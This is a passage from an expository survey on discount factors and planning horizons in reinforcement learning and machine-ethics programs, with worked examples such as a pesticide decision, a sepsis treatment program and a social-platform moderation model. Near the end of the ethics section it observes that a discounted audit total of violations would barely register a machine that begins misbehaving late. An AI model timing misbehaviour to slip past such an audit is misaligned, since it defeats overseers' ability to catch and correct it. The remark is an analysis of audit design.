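V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

V(s) is the best expected return from state s, r(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in that state, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. A program that has V needs to look only one step ahead, because V is an exact terminal value.

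The value iteration algorithm finds V by starting from any guess, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the new guess. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, explain that this works because each round multiplies the largest error in any state by at most γ. If a guess is off by at most 5 in every state, its average over the possible next states is also off by at most 5. Multiplying by γ shrinks the error, and picking the best action cannot enlarge it.

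A machine that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. Starting from 0, value iteration gives estimates of 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and comes within 1 percent of 10 after 44 rounds. When γ is 1, the estimates are 1, 2, 3 and so on, growing without limit.

### How much weight lies beyond a given step

If a program stops adding after H steps, the most it can miss is the sum of all later terms with every reward at its maximum:

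γ^H Rmax + γ^(H+1) Rmax + … = γ^H Rmax / (1 − γ)

The largest possible return is Rmax/(1 − γ), and the share of it beyond step H is γ^H. With γ at 0.99, 37 percent of the weight lies beyond the effective horizon of 100 steps, and a program must look 459 steps ahead to cover 99 percent of the total. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* avoids ambiguity by defining an "ε-effective horizon" as the number of steps that hold all but a share ε of the total weight.

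| γ | Effective horizon | Steps until a reward's weight halves | Weight beyond the effective horizon | Steps that hold 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 35% | 44 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 36% | 90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 37% | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 37% | 4,603 |

Dewanto and Gallagher also calculate how many steps are needed to keep the error below a fixed amount. With γ at 0.99, keeping it below 1 percent of the largest single-step reward takes 917 steps.

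These are worst cases, which assume that every late reward is as large as possible. They still matter for a planner that stops at H without a terminal value. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, such a planner looking 100 steps ahead could choose a plan up to 73 units worse than the best one, where the total discounted reward can range from −100 to 100.

### The pesticide decision under discounting

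Discounting changes the pesticide calculation to

score = 10 − (γ⁵ + γ⁶ + … + γ³⁰)

with one step per year. With γ at 0.90, the 26 years of harm weigh 5.5 in total, so spraying scores +4.5 and the program sprays. With γ at 0.95, the harm weighs 11.4, the score is −1.4, and the program refrains. The choice switches near γ = 0.941.

Unlike the four-year search, the program with γ at 0.90 counts the harm in year 30, at 4 percent of its size. If that harm were 1,000 units instead of 1, the program would not spray, but the four-year search still would. The weight shrinks quickly with longer delays, though. By year 200 it is less than one billionth, and only a harm of about 6 billion units in that year would stop the program from spraying.

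### A discount factor means nothing without a step length

The discount factor applies per step, so its effect in real time depends on how long a step lasts. With γ at 0.99, a reward's weight halves with every 69 steps of delay. For a program that makes 15 decisions a second, as a video-game player might, the weight halves with every 4.6 seconds of delay, and a reward one minute away gets about a ten-thousandth of its full weight. For a program that decides once every four hours, the weight halves every 11.5 days.

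Changing the step length without changing γ therefore changes the goal. Suppose a programmer moves the pesticide program from yearly to monthly steps and leaves γ at 0.95. The weight now falls by 46 percent a year instead of 5 percent, and spraying scores about +9.9, so the program sprays. To keep the original goal, the programmer would need to raise γ to about 0.9957, the twelfth root of 0.95.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, raises the same problem and adds that the discounted total is very sensitive to the discount factor when the factor is near 1. Raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of an endless reward of 1 per step from 100 to about 111.

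### Interest, survival or convenience

*Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Andrew Moore, gives three interpretations of the discount factor γ: an interest rate, the probability of living another step, and a mathematical trick that keeps the sum of rewards finite.

A discount factor γ is equivalent to an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ per step. A yearly γ of 0.95 is equivalent to about 5.3 percent interest, since 95 euros invested at that rate grow to 100 euros in a year. In the pesticide case, the switch at 0.941 corresponds to a little over 6 percent. Treating γ as an interest rate makes sense for a program that manages money, but whether it makes sense for illness caused by a contaminated well is a moral question.

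The discount factor γ can be read as the probability of surviving each step. Suppose a program does not discount its rewards, but at every step there is a 1 − γ chance that the process ends and no more rewards follow. The expected total of its rewards then exactly equals the discounted return. With γ at 0.99, the process lasts 100 steps on average and has a 37 percent chance of lasting longer, which is also the share of the total discount weight that lies beyond the effective horizon. Dewanto and Gallagher give the examples of an engine failing and a person shutting down a robot. They point out that a single γ describes such risks badly when the danger depends on the state or the agent's actions.

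A discount factor correctly describes a program's effects on other people only if the event that ends the program's rewards also ends those effects. If the farm closes, the pesticide program stops running, but the chemical stays in the ground. A γ of 0.90 would describe the harm correctly if there were a 10 percent chance each year that the villagers permanently stopped drinking from the wells, perhaps because the village got piped water.

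When neither reading applies, γ is part of the method rather than the problem. Dewanto and Gallagher call this artificial discounting. It gives finite sums and reliable convergence, and it also reduces noise in learning. A program that learns by trial and error judges an action by the rewards that follow it, but rewards that arrive much later also depend on many other actions and chance events. A lower γ removes much of this random variation, but biases the program towards early rewards. Programmers may also lower γ when they distrust the world model.

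*Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) shows how the bias can lower an agent's total reward. In a simulated grid, an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, but only half a point per step while it stands in a puddle on the way. The best route scores −6.5 in total. With γ below about 0.7, the agent prefers to stay in the puddle and scores −11.

Tessler and Mannor also trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot with different values of γ and judged each version by its total undiscounted reward. Below 0.99, performance fell because the robot did not plan far enough ahead. Above 0.99, it fell because learning became unstable. To fix this, they kept γ low and trained a second program to supply substitute rewards, chosen so that an agent that discounts them will do well on the original undiscounted total. This improved the robot's results throughout the stable range, including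 at 0.99.

### When the risk itself is uncertain

A constant γ assumes that the agent knows the risk at each step exactly. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, relax this assumption, using a result that Sozou published in 1998. If the risk is a known constant λ, the chance of surviving for t steps is e^(−λt), which is ordinary discounting with γ = e^(−λ). If the agent knows only that λ averages k, and considers high values exponentially less likely than low ones, the chance of surviving becomes

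1 / (1 + kt)

Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). These weights fall more slowly at long delays, because a process that has lasted a long time probably had a low risk of ending at each step. With k at 0.01, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.09, while a constant γ of 0.99 gives it a weight of 0.00004.

This difference can change the decision in the pesticide case. Suppose the annual risk that the villagers stop using the wells averages 0.1. If the program treats the risk as exactly 0.1, spraying scores +4.1. If it treats the risk as uncertain in the way that Sozou described, spraying scores −0.3, so the program does not spray. The score is lower because the second calculation gives more weight to the possibility that people will still be drinking the water decades later.

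Many experiments suggest that people and animals discount roughly hyperbolically. Fedus and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers 1 million dollars today to 1.1 million tomorrow, but prefers 1.1 million in 366 days to 1 million in 365. Someone who restarted the same hyperbolic curve each day would change their mind as the dates approached. Uncertainty about risk does not by itself cause this inconsistency. An agent that survives ten years has learned that the risk is probably lower than it thought, so if k started at 0.1 per year, it should now be 0.05. If the agent updates k this way, the ratio between the weights of any two fixed dates stays the same, as time consistency requires.

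Fedus and colleagues trained an agent to discount hyperbolically by having one neural network predict returns under many values of γ and then combining the predictions. Predicting returns under several values of γ often improved a strong Atari-playing agent even when it did not use hyperbolic discounting to choose its actions. Ali's *Non-exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports better results from hyperbolic discounting on game levels that differed from those in training, where agents face more uncertainty about risk. Ali adds that an agent able to estimate the actual risk could use the matching constant γ instead.

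### Discount factors that vary with the situation

Pitis questions whether a constant γ can represent every reasonable set of preferences. In one example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Walking forever on the high path is worth 50, on the middle path 0, and on the low path 100. Each plan that starts on one path and jumps down later has its own value.

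These values do not seem irrational, but no program with a constant γ and one reward for each action on each path can reproduce them. With γ at 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and the plans that involve jumping imply that staying on the low path is worth −30 and staying on the middle path −20. This reverses the order of the two, as does every other γ below 1.

Pitis then derives a more general rule from seven axioms. Four are standard conditions of expected utility theory, such as the condition that an agent cannot prefer each of two options to the other. The other three concern planning:

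- Actions that the agent will never be in a position to take do not affect a plan's value.
- The agent ranks later plans the same way before and after it takes an action.
- What happens in the first n steps determines a plan's value ever more closely as n grows.

Any preferences that satisfy the axioms fit the formula

U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected value of what follows)

where the factor Γ can differ for every state and action. It can even exceed 1, so that some actions make later consequences count for more, provided that weights still shrink in the long run. Earlier theorists had ruled out factors above 1 because repeating the same action forever would then give an infinite value. Pitis replies that an agent need not have preferences about impossible sequences, such as a chess game in which a player makes the same pawn move forever.

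For any such set of preferences, a designer can still find rewards that make a program with a constant γ identify the best plan and value it correctly. However, the program may value worse plans incorrectly and rank them in the wrong order. This matters because real programs seldom find the best plan and have to choose among imperfect ones.

### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

Another way to handle an endless task is to maximise the average reward per step over unlimited time. This method needs no γ and gives no advantage to early rewards. The 1996 survey illustrates the difference with a choice among three paths. The first gives 2 points per step from the third step onwards, the second 10 per step from the sixth, and the third 11 per step from the seventh.

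| Rule | First path | Second path | Third path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over five steps | **6** | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.9 | 16.2 | **59.0** | 58.5 |
| Long-run average per step | 2 | 10 | **11** |

With discounting, the first path is best when γ is below about 0.585, the second between 0.585 and 0.909, and the third above 0.909. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates the general result that, when a problem has finitely many states and actions, the range of γ from 0 to 1 divides into finitely many segments, each with its own best policy. A policy that remains best for every γ from some threshold up to 1 is called Blackwell optimal, after the mathematician David Blackwell, who introduced the idea in 1962. The third path is Blackwell optimal in this example.

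In the pesticide case, the threshold is 0.941, and the Blackwell-optimal choice is not to spray. The average-reward rule cannot choose between the options, because all the benefits and harms end by year 30, so both options average 0 over unlimited time. Dewanto and Gallagher describe this as a general weakness of average reward, which ignores everything that happens only for a limited time. One remedy is to break ties by comparing the total rewards that come before the long run, which are −16 for spraying and 0 for not spraying.

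### The argument against discounting in continuing tasks

Naik, Shariff and colleagues argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) that discounting does not suit continuing tasks such as routing internet traffic or cooling a data centre. Their main objection concerns programs that cannot represent every possible policy, as is the case for almost any program that uses a neural network on a large problem.

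In the usual definition, a discounted policy is optimal if its return is at least as high as that of every other policy in every state. Such a policy exists when the program can choose freely in each state. But an irrigation controller might be able to represent only two policies, one better in wet spells and the other in dry spells. Each has a higher return in some states, so neither is optimal under this definition.

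A designer could rank the two policies by averaging their returns over states, but Naik and colleagues object to the obvious ways of doing this. Counting only the starting state gives too much importance to a situation that a long-running program may never see again. Weighting each state by how often the policy visits it is more sensible, but it ranks policies by their average reward, whatever the value of γ. Under this weighting, the expected reward at every step is the policy's average reward, so the average discounted return is the average reward divided by 1 − γ.

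Ordinary discounted algorithms choose the action with the highest discounted return from the current state instead of maximising this quantity, so γ does affect their behaviour. In an example from Naik and colleagues, two actions each lead back to the start in five steps. One brings 1 point immediately, and the other brings 2 points at the end. The program chooses the second, better action only when γ exceeds about 0.84.

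Raising γ above the Blackwell threshold would solve the problem in principle. But the threshold depends on how long actions take to have their effects, which is not known in advance, and many algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats these objections and notes that raising γ works best when the best action is much better than the alternatives.

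For two-player games, *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) considers all the one-player problems that result from fixing one player's strategy. If γ is above the threshold for each of these problems, it is also high enough for the game.

Dewanto and Gallagher agree that artificial discount factors are troublesome, but they also describe what a programmer loses by dropping them. Discounted methods work whatever the structure of the problem, while average-reward methods require knowing or assuming things such as whether a program can get permanently stuck in one of several separate groups of states. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (Roger, Qian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of convergence. Without γ, errors shrink reliably only if the influence of the starting state fades quickly. The paper's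 method pulls the program towards a known policy that has this property, which speeds up learning but makes the final answer less accurate.

The objection to counting only the starting state is also much weaker when a program makes a single decision. In the pesticide case, the program makes its choice in the starting state, so a designer has good reason to judge the choice from there. Naik and colleagues' argument is strongest for machines that run for years and repeatedly face the same kinds of decision.

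### Discount factors in the training of language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 at the end for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because each task ends, the return is finite without discounting, and many training methods leave the discount factor γ at 1.

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) lowered γ slightly to make models reason more briefly. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for every token of reasoning, but did not discount a separate reward for correct formatting. They proved that when γ is close enough to 1, the best policy answers correctly most often and, among equally accurate policies, has the shortest correct answers. This is a case of Blackwell optimality.

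How close γ must be to 1 depends on how long the answers are. Suppose one way of answering is always correct and takes 500 tokens, and another is correct 90 percent of the time and takes 100. Training favours the more accurate one only if γ is above about 0.9997.

Ayoub and colleagues lowered γ as far as they could without reducing accuracy in training. On a set of school mathematics problems, the average length of answers from the model Qwen2.5 7B fell from 218 tokens to 170, while its accuracy stayed at 91 percent. On harder competition problems, Phi-4's answers shortened from 1,264 tokens to 800 and its accuracy rose from 14 to 19 percent, though its accuracy on another set of problems fell by about one point. In tests with a smaller model, lower values of γ shortened answers further but could reduce accuracy.

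Discounting did more damage in experiments on agents that work over many turns. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to operate simulated phone and office applications, for example to move a wake-up alarm and switch off the others. After each turn, the method reran the checks that decide whether the task is complete and rewarded any progress. It used γ = 1 because the number of turns is limited, so the total reward is finite without discounting.

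When Ma and colleagues lowered γ to 0.95 per turn, their small, medium and large models all did worse. The agents learned to finish sooner and gave up on hard tasks that needed more turns. GiGPO, a rival method, received the same progress rewards but uses a γ of 0.95 by default. With the large model, GiGPO completed 57 percent of the tasks in the easier of two tests, while a standard method that rewards only the final outcome completed 75 percent. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to GiGPO's discount factor. With γ at 0.95, a reward for success on the thirtieth turn counts for less than a quarter of its full value at the first turn. If a turn contains 200 tokens, 0.95 per turn is equivalent to about 0.9997 per token, so two training methods with very different settings can discount equally.

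Even with a γ of 1, such an agent has a finite horizon, because its return ends when it declares the task complete or runs out of turns. Later consequences affect training only if the final checks can detect their causes. If the agent sets the alarm for the wrong day and no check examines the date, the user's missed appointment does not affect training.

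## Horizons and discount factors in systems built to make ethical choices

Most of the programs described so far are built to produce a high score in a game, a stable reactor or a short correct answer. In the small field of machine ethics, researchers build programs whose rewards represent harm and benefit to people. The horizon and discount factor help determine whose harm counts in these programs, yet several designers give no value for either.

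### Two early utilitarian programs

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, an advice program based on hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. The user describes each possible action, names each person it would affect, and picks a level of pleasure and a likelihood for each person. The five levels of pleasure run from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable), and the program treats the three likelihoods as 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each action and recommends the action with the highest total.

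The program has no input for when an effect occurs, so its horizon is however far ahead the user thinks. Suppose a farmer enters the pesticide decision. The farmer's gain is very pleasurable and very likely, which scores 1.6. Each person who drinks from the wells suffers a somewhat displeasurable and somewhat likely effect, which scores −0.5. If the farmer lists three such people, spraying scores +0.1 and Jeremy recommends it. With a fourth, the score is −0.4. The people who will drink the water in year 30 are easy to forget, because the form requires names and they may not have been born yet.

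Anderson and colleagues say they simplified the inputs, but they give no reason for leaving out time. They later abandoned the theory because it can permit violations of individual rights, such as killing one person to save five. Their next system weighed several duties against each other and combined the intensity and duration of each into a single number.

In *The Utilibot Project*, Cloos (2005) sketched a household robot that would choose actions by their effect on its owner's health. It would mop the floor, make tea and clean the kitchen counter, and it would call an ambulance if the owner's vital signs suggested a heart attack or a stroke. It would rate health on a scale from −1000 for death to +1000 for ideal vital signs. The design treats the home as a Markov decision process and solves it by policy iteration, an algorithm that scores a policy, changes it wherever another action would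 score higher, and repeats until no change improves it.

Cloos states neither a horizon nor a discount factor. In its usual form, policy iteration needs a discount factor below 1 or a task that is sure to end. Mopping a floor is such a task, but looking after someone's health has no obvious last step.

Designers can also account for some delayed harms by penalizing the states that lead to them. If the robot sprays cleaning fluid on food, the poisoning happens later, when somebody eats it. Cloos proposes penalizing the state in which food is on the counter while the robot is spraying. With that penalty, the robot would avoid the harm even if it looked only one step ahead, provided that the designer had anticipated the harm.

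Cloos answers the objection that nobody can calculate every consequence of an act with the usual reply that utilitarianism is a criterion of rightness and not a decision procedure. This explains why the robot may stop counting consequences at some point, but not which point it should choose. Cloos does defend limits on people and places. The first version would serve one user in a controlled environment because the number of possible emergencies grows exponentially.

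### Ten seconds ahead

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) describe a small wheeled robot they built and give exact numbers for it. The robot drives towards a goal in an arena containing a hole that exists only in software. A second robot, which stands in for a human and cannot detect the hole, drives straight towards it. The first robot simulates its own possible moves together with the other's movement, and scores the danger to each robot from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

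In their illustration of the method, the robot has four options. Turning left keeps the robot safe (0) but lets the human fall (10). Turning right causes a low-speed collision that scores 4 for both but keeps the human out of the hole. If the human were equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot would protect itself. Because the options differ for the human, it picks the collision, which is the least dangerous option for the human.

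The robot looks 10 seconds ahead and repeats the whole calculation every half second, which makes it a receding-horizon planner. Winfield and colleagues attribute the 10-second limit to how much movement they could simulate in each half second. Their simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could cover about 300 seconds of movement, enough for 30 moves of 10 seconds each. A 20-second horizon would have allowed 15 moves, and a one-minute horizon five. They report that the stand-in human travels 0.7 metres in 10 seconds, in an arena 2.2 metres long, but they don't say why they preferred more moves to a longer horizon.

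With one human in danger, the robot intercepted it every time. With two humans heading for the hole, it saved at least one in about 58 percent of 33 runs and both in 9 percent. In one failure that the researchers describe, the robot predicted both falls but scored the two rescues equally, so it tried to reach both humans and saved neither. A longer horizon would not have broken that tie. The robot succeeded when small random differences in starting position and timing made one danger show up before the other.

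*Experiments in artificial culture*, a later article on the same kind of robot, reports the same settings of 30 actions, a 10-second horizon and a new calculation every half second. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, describes the robots' ethics as simple and consequentialist, with rules based on Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics. That law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let a human come to harm. It sets no time limit, but the robots apply it only to the next 10 seconds. This is long enough for a robot to deal with a hole in the floor, but not to prevent a harm that requires action a minute in advance.

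*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) describes a planner that compares possible paths for the next few seconds of driving. For each path, it estimates the risk to every road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by the severity of the likely injury. It then weighs several principles, including minimizing total risk and giving priority to the person worst off. An injury's effects on someone's later life influence the choice only through the severity score.

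### A treatment program that counts deaths

Medical decisions take longer to show their effects. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning on past patients' records to train a program to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program chose doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Each step lasted four hours, and a patient's record covered at most 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. The program received +100 at the end of the record if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if not.

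"The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care" sets the discount factor at 0.99 for a moral reason, that late deaths should matter nearly as much as early ones. The value is consistent with that aim. With four-hour steps, the effective horizon of 100 steps is almost 17 days, and a reward at the end of a 72-hour record keeps more than 80 percent of its weight when valued from the start.

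The 90-day outcome limits what counts much more than the discount factor does. A patient who dies on day 91 counts as a survivor, and disability among survivors doesn't count. Within the 90 days, the program hardly distinguishes early deaths from late ones. If two patients have records of equal length, a death on day 5 and a death on day 85 bring the same penalty at the same step. This kind of outcome is easy to use because hospital records show whether a patient died, while they contain much less about how well a survivor lived.

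### Formal models of moral planning

Philosophers disagree about which moral theory is correct. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, therefore trained agents that divide their confidence among several theories. The agents faced versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it to a track where it will hit one. The experiments used a utilitarian theory, which counted all harm, and a deontological theory, which here counted only harm the agent itself caused.

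Their equations give each theory its own discount factor, but they set all of them to 1 for simplicity, because every test episode was short and finite. They add that the choice of discounting probably has ethical implications, such as how much priority the present has over the future, and that different moral theories may imply different discount functions. Giving the theories different discount functions could lead to the kind of procrastination that Pitis described for objectives with different discount factors.

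In one experiment, Ecoffet and Lehman show that the length of an episode can change a moral choice even without discounting. The agent's two moral theories each had a fixed number of votes to use over the episode. When the episode contained one trolley, both theories used all their votes on it, so the theory the agent had more confidence in won, however many people were on the track. Ecoffet and Lehman then put two trolleys in each episode and hid how many people the second one threatened until it arrived. The theories saved votes when the first trolley threatened few people, and the number of people began to affect the decision.

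Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, use a finite horizon and no discount factor. In their example, a diabetic man named Hal has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. A delivery will reach Hal in two hours. If he waits, he has a 60 percent chance of dying each hour, so his chance of surviving until the delivery is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. If he steals, there is a 60 percent chance that both live. With each death scored at −10, the expected value is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting.

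For each possible course of events, their planner checks from the end whether another plan would have been better and whether this was foreseeable at the start. It then picks the plan least open to such regret, rather than simply the one with the higher number. The horizon therefore also sets the moment from which the planner looks back.

In the full experiment, that moment is the delivery after 200 minutes, which the planner reaches in 20 steps of 10 minutes. Kolker and colleagues justify this end point by arguing that the dilemma no longer applies once the insulin arrives. Some consequences last longer. An arrest affects the plan because it forces Hal to wait without insulin, but a trial next month has no effect on it. The model also leaves out Carla's trust in her neighbour, and the researchers assume that Hal replaces what he took.

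Their program solved this small problem in less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. But they expect computing time and memory to grow exponentially, because the number of possible histories does, so they recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. They also suggest a version that looks only a set number of steps ahead. The horizon would then depend on the computer's limits instead of the story.

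Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, aim to judge a machine by its whole course of behaviour and not by single actions. Their program checks each action that a controller proposes and changes it as little as possible to reduce violations of norms such as safety and privacy. The general objective is

J = E[ Σ γ^k (R − βΨ) ], summed from k = 0 to H

Here R is the reward for the task, Ψ is the size of any violation, and β sets how heavily violations count. The researchers identify a useful range for β, roughly 0.8 to 2.0, but give no value for the horizon H or the discount factor γ.

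The filter is the case H = 0, which covers only the current step. In a test with four simulated agents crossing the same space, filters of this kind cut near-collisions from 18.7 to 2.4 percent of time steps. The share of completed tasks also fell, from 96.4 to 91.5 percent. Batzorig and colleagues leave a longer look-ahead as an extension that would need more computation.

They also propose that human overseers could audit a running total of violations, which they call mechanical guilt. The total discounts each violation according to how long after the start of operation it occurs. If γ were 0.99, a violation at step 459 would add about 1 percent as much guilt as the same violation at the first step. An auditor relying on this total would hardly notice a machine that began to misbehave late, so an audit needs γ = 1 or a total that restarts regularly.

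### Fairness rules as a discount factor of zero

Card and Smith extend their formula for act consequentialism to show time explicitly:

a* = argmaxₐ Σ γ^t E[ v(s_(t+1)) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The state s_(t+1) is the condition of the world t + 1 steps after the decision, and v is its moral value. If γ is 1, all times count equally, and if γ is 0, only the first state after the decision counts. Two people can therefore agree about values and the likely effects of an action but disagree about what to do because they weigh the distant future differently.

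Computer scientists use rules to check whether a program treats groups fairly, and Card and Smith argue that these rules account only for immediate consequences, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. One such rule requires a bank's program to approve the same share of older and younger applicants. Another requires it to approve the same share of those in each group who would repay. The rules look consequentialist because people test them on real outcomes, but they leave out a loan's later effects and its effects on anyone except the applicant. A loan may pay for an education or lead to financial ruin, and a lending policy can affect a whole economy, as the subprime mortgage crisis showed.

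The comparison with γ = 0 depends on how long a step is. Repayment may take years, so if one step lasts as long as the loan, the second rule covers a fairly long period, but it still leaves out the loan's effect on the borrower's life.

Card and Smith accept that some discounting is hard to avoid in practice, because predictions get worse further into the future. But they argue that decision makers may owe more attention to future generations than to the present one, since people not yet born cannot speak up for themselves. They also caution that any policy placing a definite burden on people now for a possible later gain should have to meet a high standard.

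### Where the limits came from

| System | How far it looks | Discount factor | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy | Whatever the user enters | None | None |
| Utilibot (design only) | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Winfield's robots | 10 seconds | None | Simulation time |
| Sepsis program | 72 hours of treatment, survival at 90 days | 0.99 per 4 hours | Late deaths should count nearly as much as early ones |
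| Trolley agents | End of a short episode | 1 | Simplicity |
| Insulin planner | 2 hours or 200 minutes | None | The delivery ends the dilemma |
| Conscience filter | Current step | No value given | Longer look-ahead costs more computation |

Computing time limited how far ahead Winfield's robots and the conscience filter could look. The sepsis program's horizon depended on its data, because it could learn only from outcomes that hospitals had recorded. In the trolley and insulin problems, the researchers decided where the problem ends. The sepsis program has the only setting in the table chosen for a moral reason. That reason concerns how much weight to give deaths within the 90 days and does not explain why counting should stop there.

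A short horizon may leave out very few of the consequences of a hole in the floor or a late delivery, but a designer takes a risk by reusing the same settings for decisions with longer effects.

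## Which consequences a short horizon leaves out

A short horizon favours actions whose benefits come early, because late consequences tend to differ from early ones. A cut-off that left out good and bad consequences at random would also make some choices wrong, but it would not favour any type of action.

### Why the error has a direction

People usually consider an action because they expect a benefit from it, and the benefits they notice most easily come soon. A farmer considers spraying for the sake of this year's crop, and nobody would propose it if it ruined the crop and later poisoned the wells too. Because people rarely consider actions that go badly from start to finish, the early results of the actions they do consider tend to be better than the late ones.

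Investments are the main exception because their costs come first. An evaluator with a short horizon rejects them, as it did the machine repair, and again chooses the option with better early results.

Many actions also move value from the future to the present. Suppose a program compares two loans. One brings 100 now and costs 120 in year 6, and the other brings 200 now and costs 260 in year 6. With a five-year horizon, the program leaves out the repayments, scores the loans +100 and +200, and takes the larger one. With repayments included, the larger loan is worth −60, the smaller loan −20, and not borrowing 0, so the program has chosen the worst option. It ranks the larger loan highest because that loan takes the most from the years beyond the horizon.

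Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, describe a similar pattern in chatbots. Developers train them partly on ratings that users give right after a conversation, and these ratings capture benefits such as faster work, comfort and company. The possible harms, such as lost skills, emotional dependence and weaker friendships, take months or years to appear. Their review of earlier research also includes late benefits. For example, rehearsing a difficult conversation with a chatbot can make a person more confident in the real one. The review shows that immediate ratings miss both kinds of late effect, but it does not measure whether the harms outweigh the benefits.

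### What falls outside the window

A delayed harm is a single bad result that arrives after the last step counted. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) gives the example of a loan that becomes a burdensome debt. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) describes an earlier finding that a lender who equalises approval rates in a single round can lower the later welfare of the group this was meant to help. For instance, a borrower who defaults may find it harder to get the next loan.

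Harm that accumulates slowly is harder to detect because no single step does noticeable damage. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI. Their productivity rose at first, but their expertise gradually eroded. A planner that considered only one day at a time would find, every day, a clear gain in work and almost no loss of skill. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) describes a similar loop in schools. A program gives fewer resources to pupils it predicts will do poorly, their results stay low, and the next prediction is low again. Each year's predictions can be accurate while the pupils fall further behind.

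Some actions do no harm inside the window but remove choices that a person would have wanted later. Suppose a school's program advises a pupil to drop mathematics at 15 because the pupil's average mark will rise. As a result, the pupil can't study engineering at 18. If there was a 30 percent chance that the pupil would have wanted to, and engineering would have been worth 10 units more than the next best course, the advice caused an average loss of 3 units, which the pupil's marks don't reflect. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that the people who govern such systems should consider the futures that decisions close off as well as the results they produce. A person may lose the time, confidence or standing needed to return to an option they once had.

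When an investment's returns come late, a short horizon leaves out good consequences. A bank that looks one round ahead lends to the applicants most likely to repay now. Applicants with weaker scores might raise them by repaying a first loan and become good customers in later rounds, but the bank doesn't count those rounds. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) studies repeated decisions of this type. It proves that simple policies that prioritize raising people's scores guarantee a low price of fairness, the amount a decision maker gives up by treating groups fairly.

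Other people's reactions also take time, because people have to notice an action and decide how to respond. A shop that raises its prices takes in more money the next day, but some of its customers leave over the following months. A program that looks ahead only one week would keep raising prices.

Effects on people not yet born, such as the children who will drink from the wells in year 30, come last. A horizon shorter than nine months leaves out the whole life of every child conceived after the decision, even if the designer didn't intend a moral judgement. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* says that the energy use and environmental burdens of computing may harm future generations, but adds that establishing the harm requires estimates for the particular system.

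### A worked example: sanctions and resentment

In a small model from *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026), a short horizon reverses a choice because it misses a delayed reaction. The model has two extremists, two moderates and a connector, all accounts on a social platform. The extremists are linked to each other, as are the moderates, and the connector is linked to all four. Each account has a polarisation score, which starts at 1 for the extremists, 0.6 for the connector and 0 for the moderates.

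The platform's moderator can sanction accounts once, at the start. A sanction immediately lowers an account's polarisation to 0.2 and cuts its influence on other accounts to a tenth. It also creates resentment, which starts at 1 and fades by 5 percent per step. At each step, an account's polarisation becomes 0.9 times the influence-weighted average of its own score and its neighbours' scores, plus a fifth of any resentment it holds. Welfare at each step is negative and falls as accounts become more polarised and, to a smaller degree, as linked accounts disagree more. Total welfare discounts later steps with γ = 0.9.

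| Steps counted | No sanction | Extremists only | Extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | **−0.088** |
| 10 | −1.304 | **−0.581** | −0.715 |
| No limit | −1.348 | **−0.634** | −0.955 |

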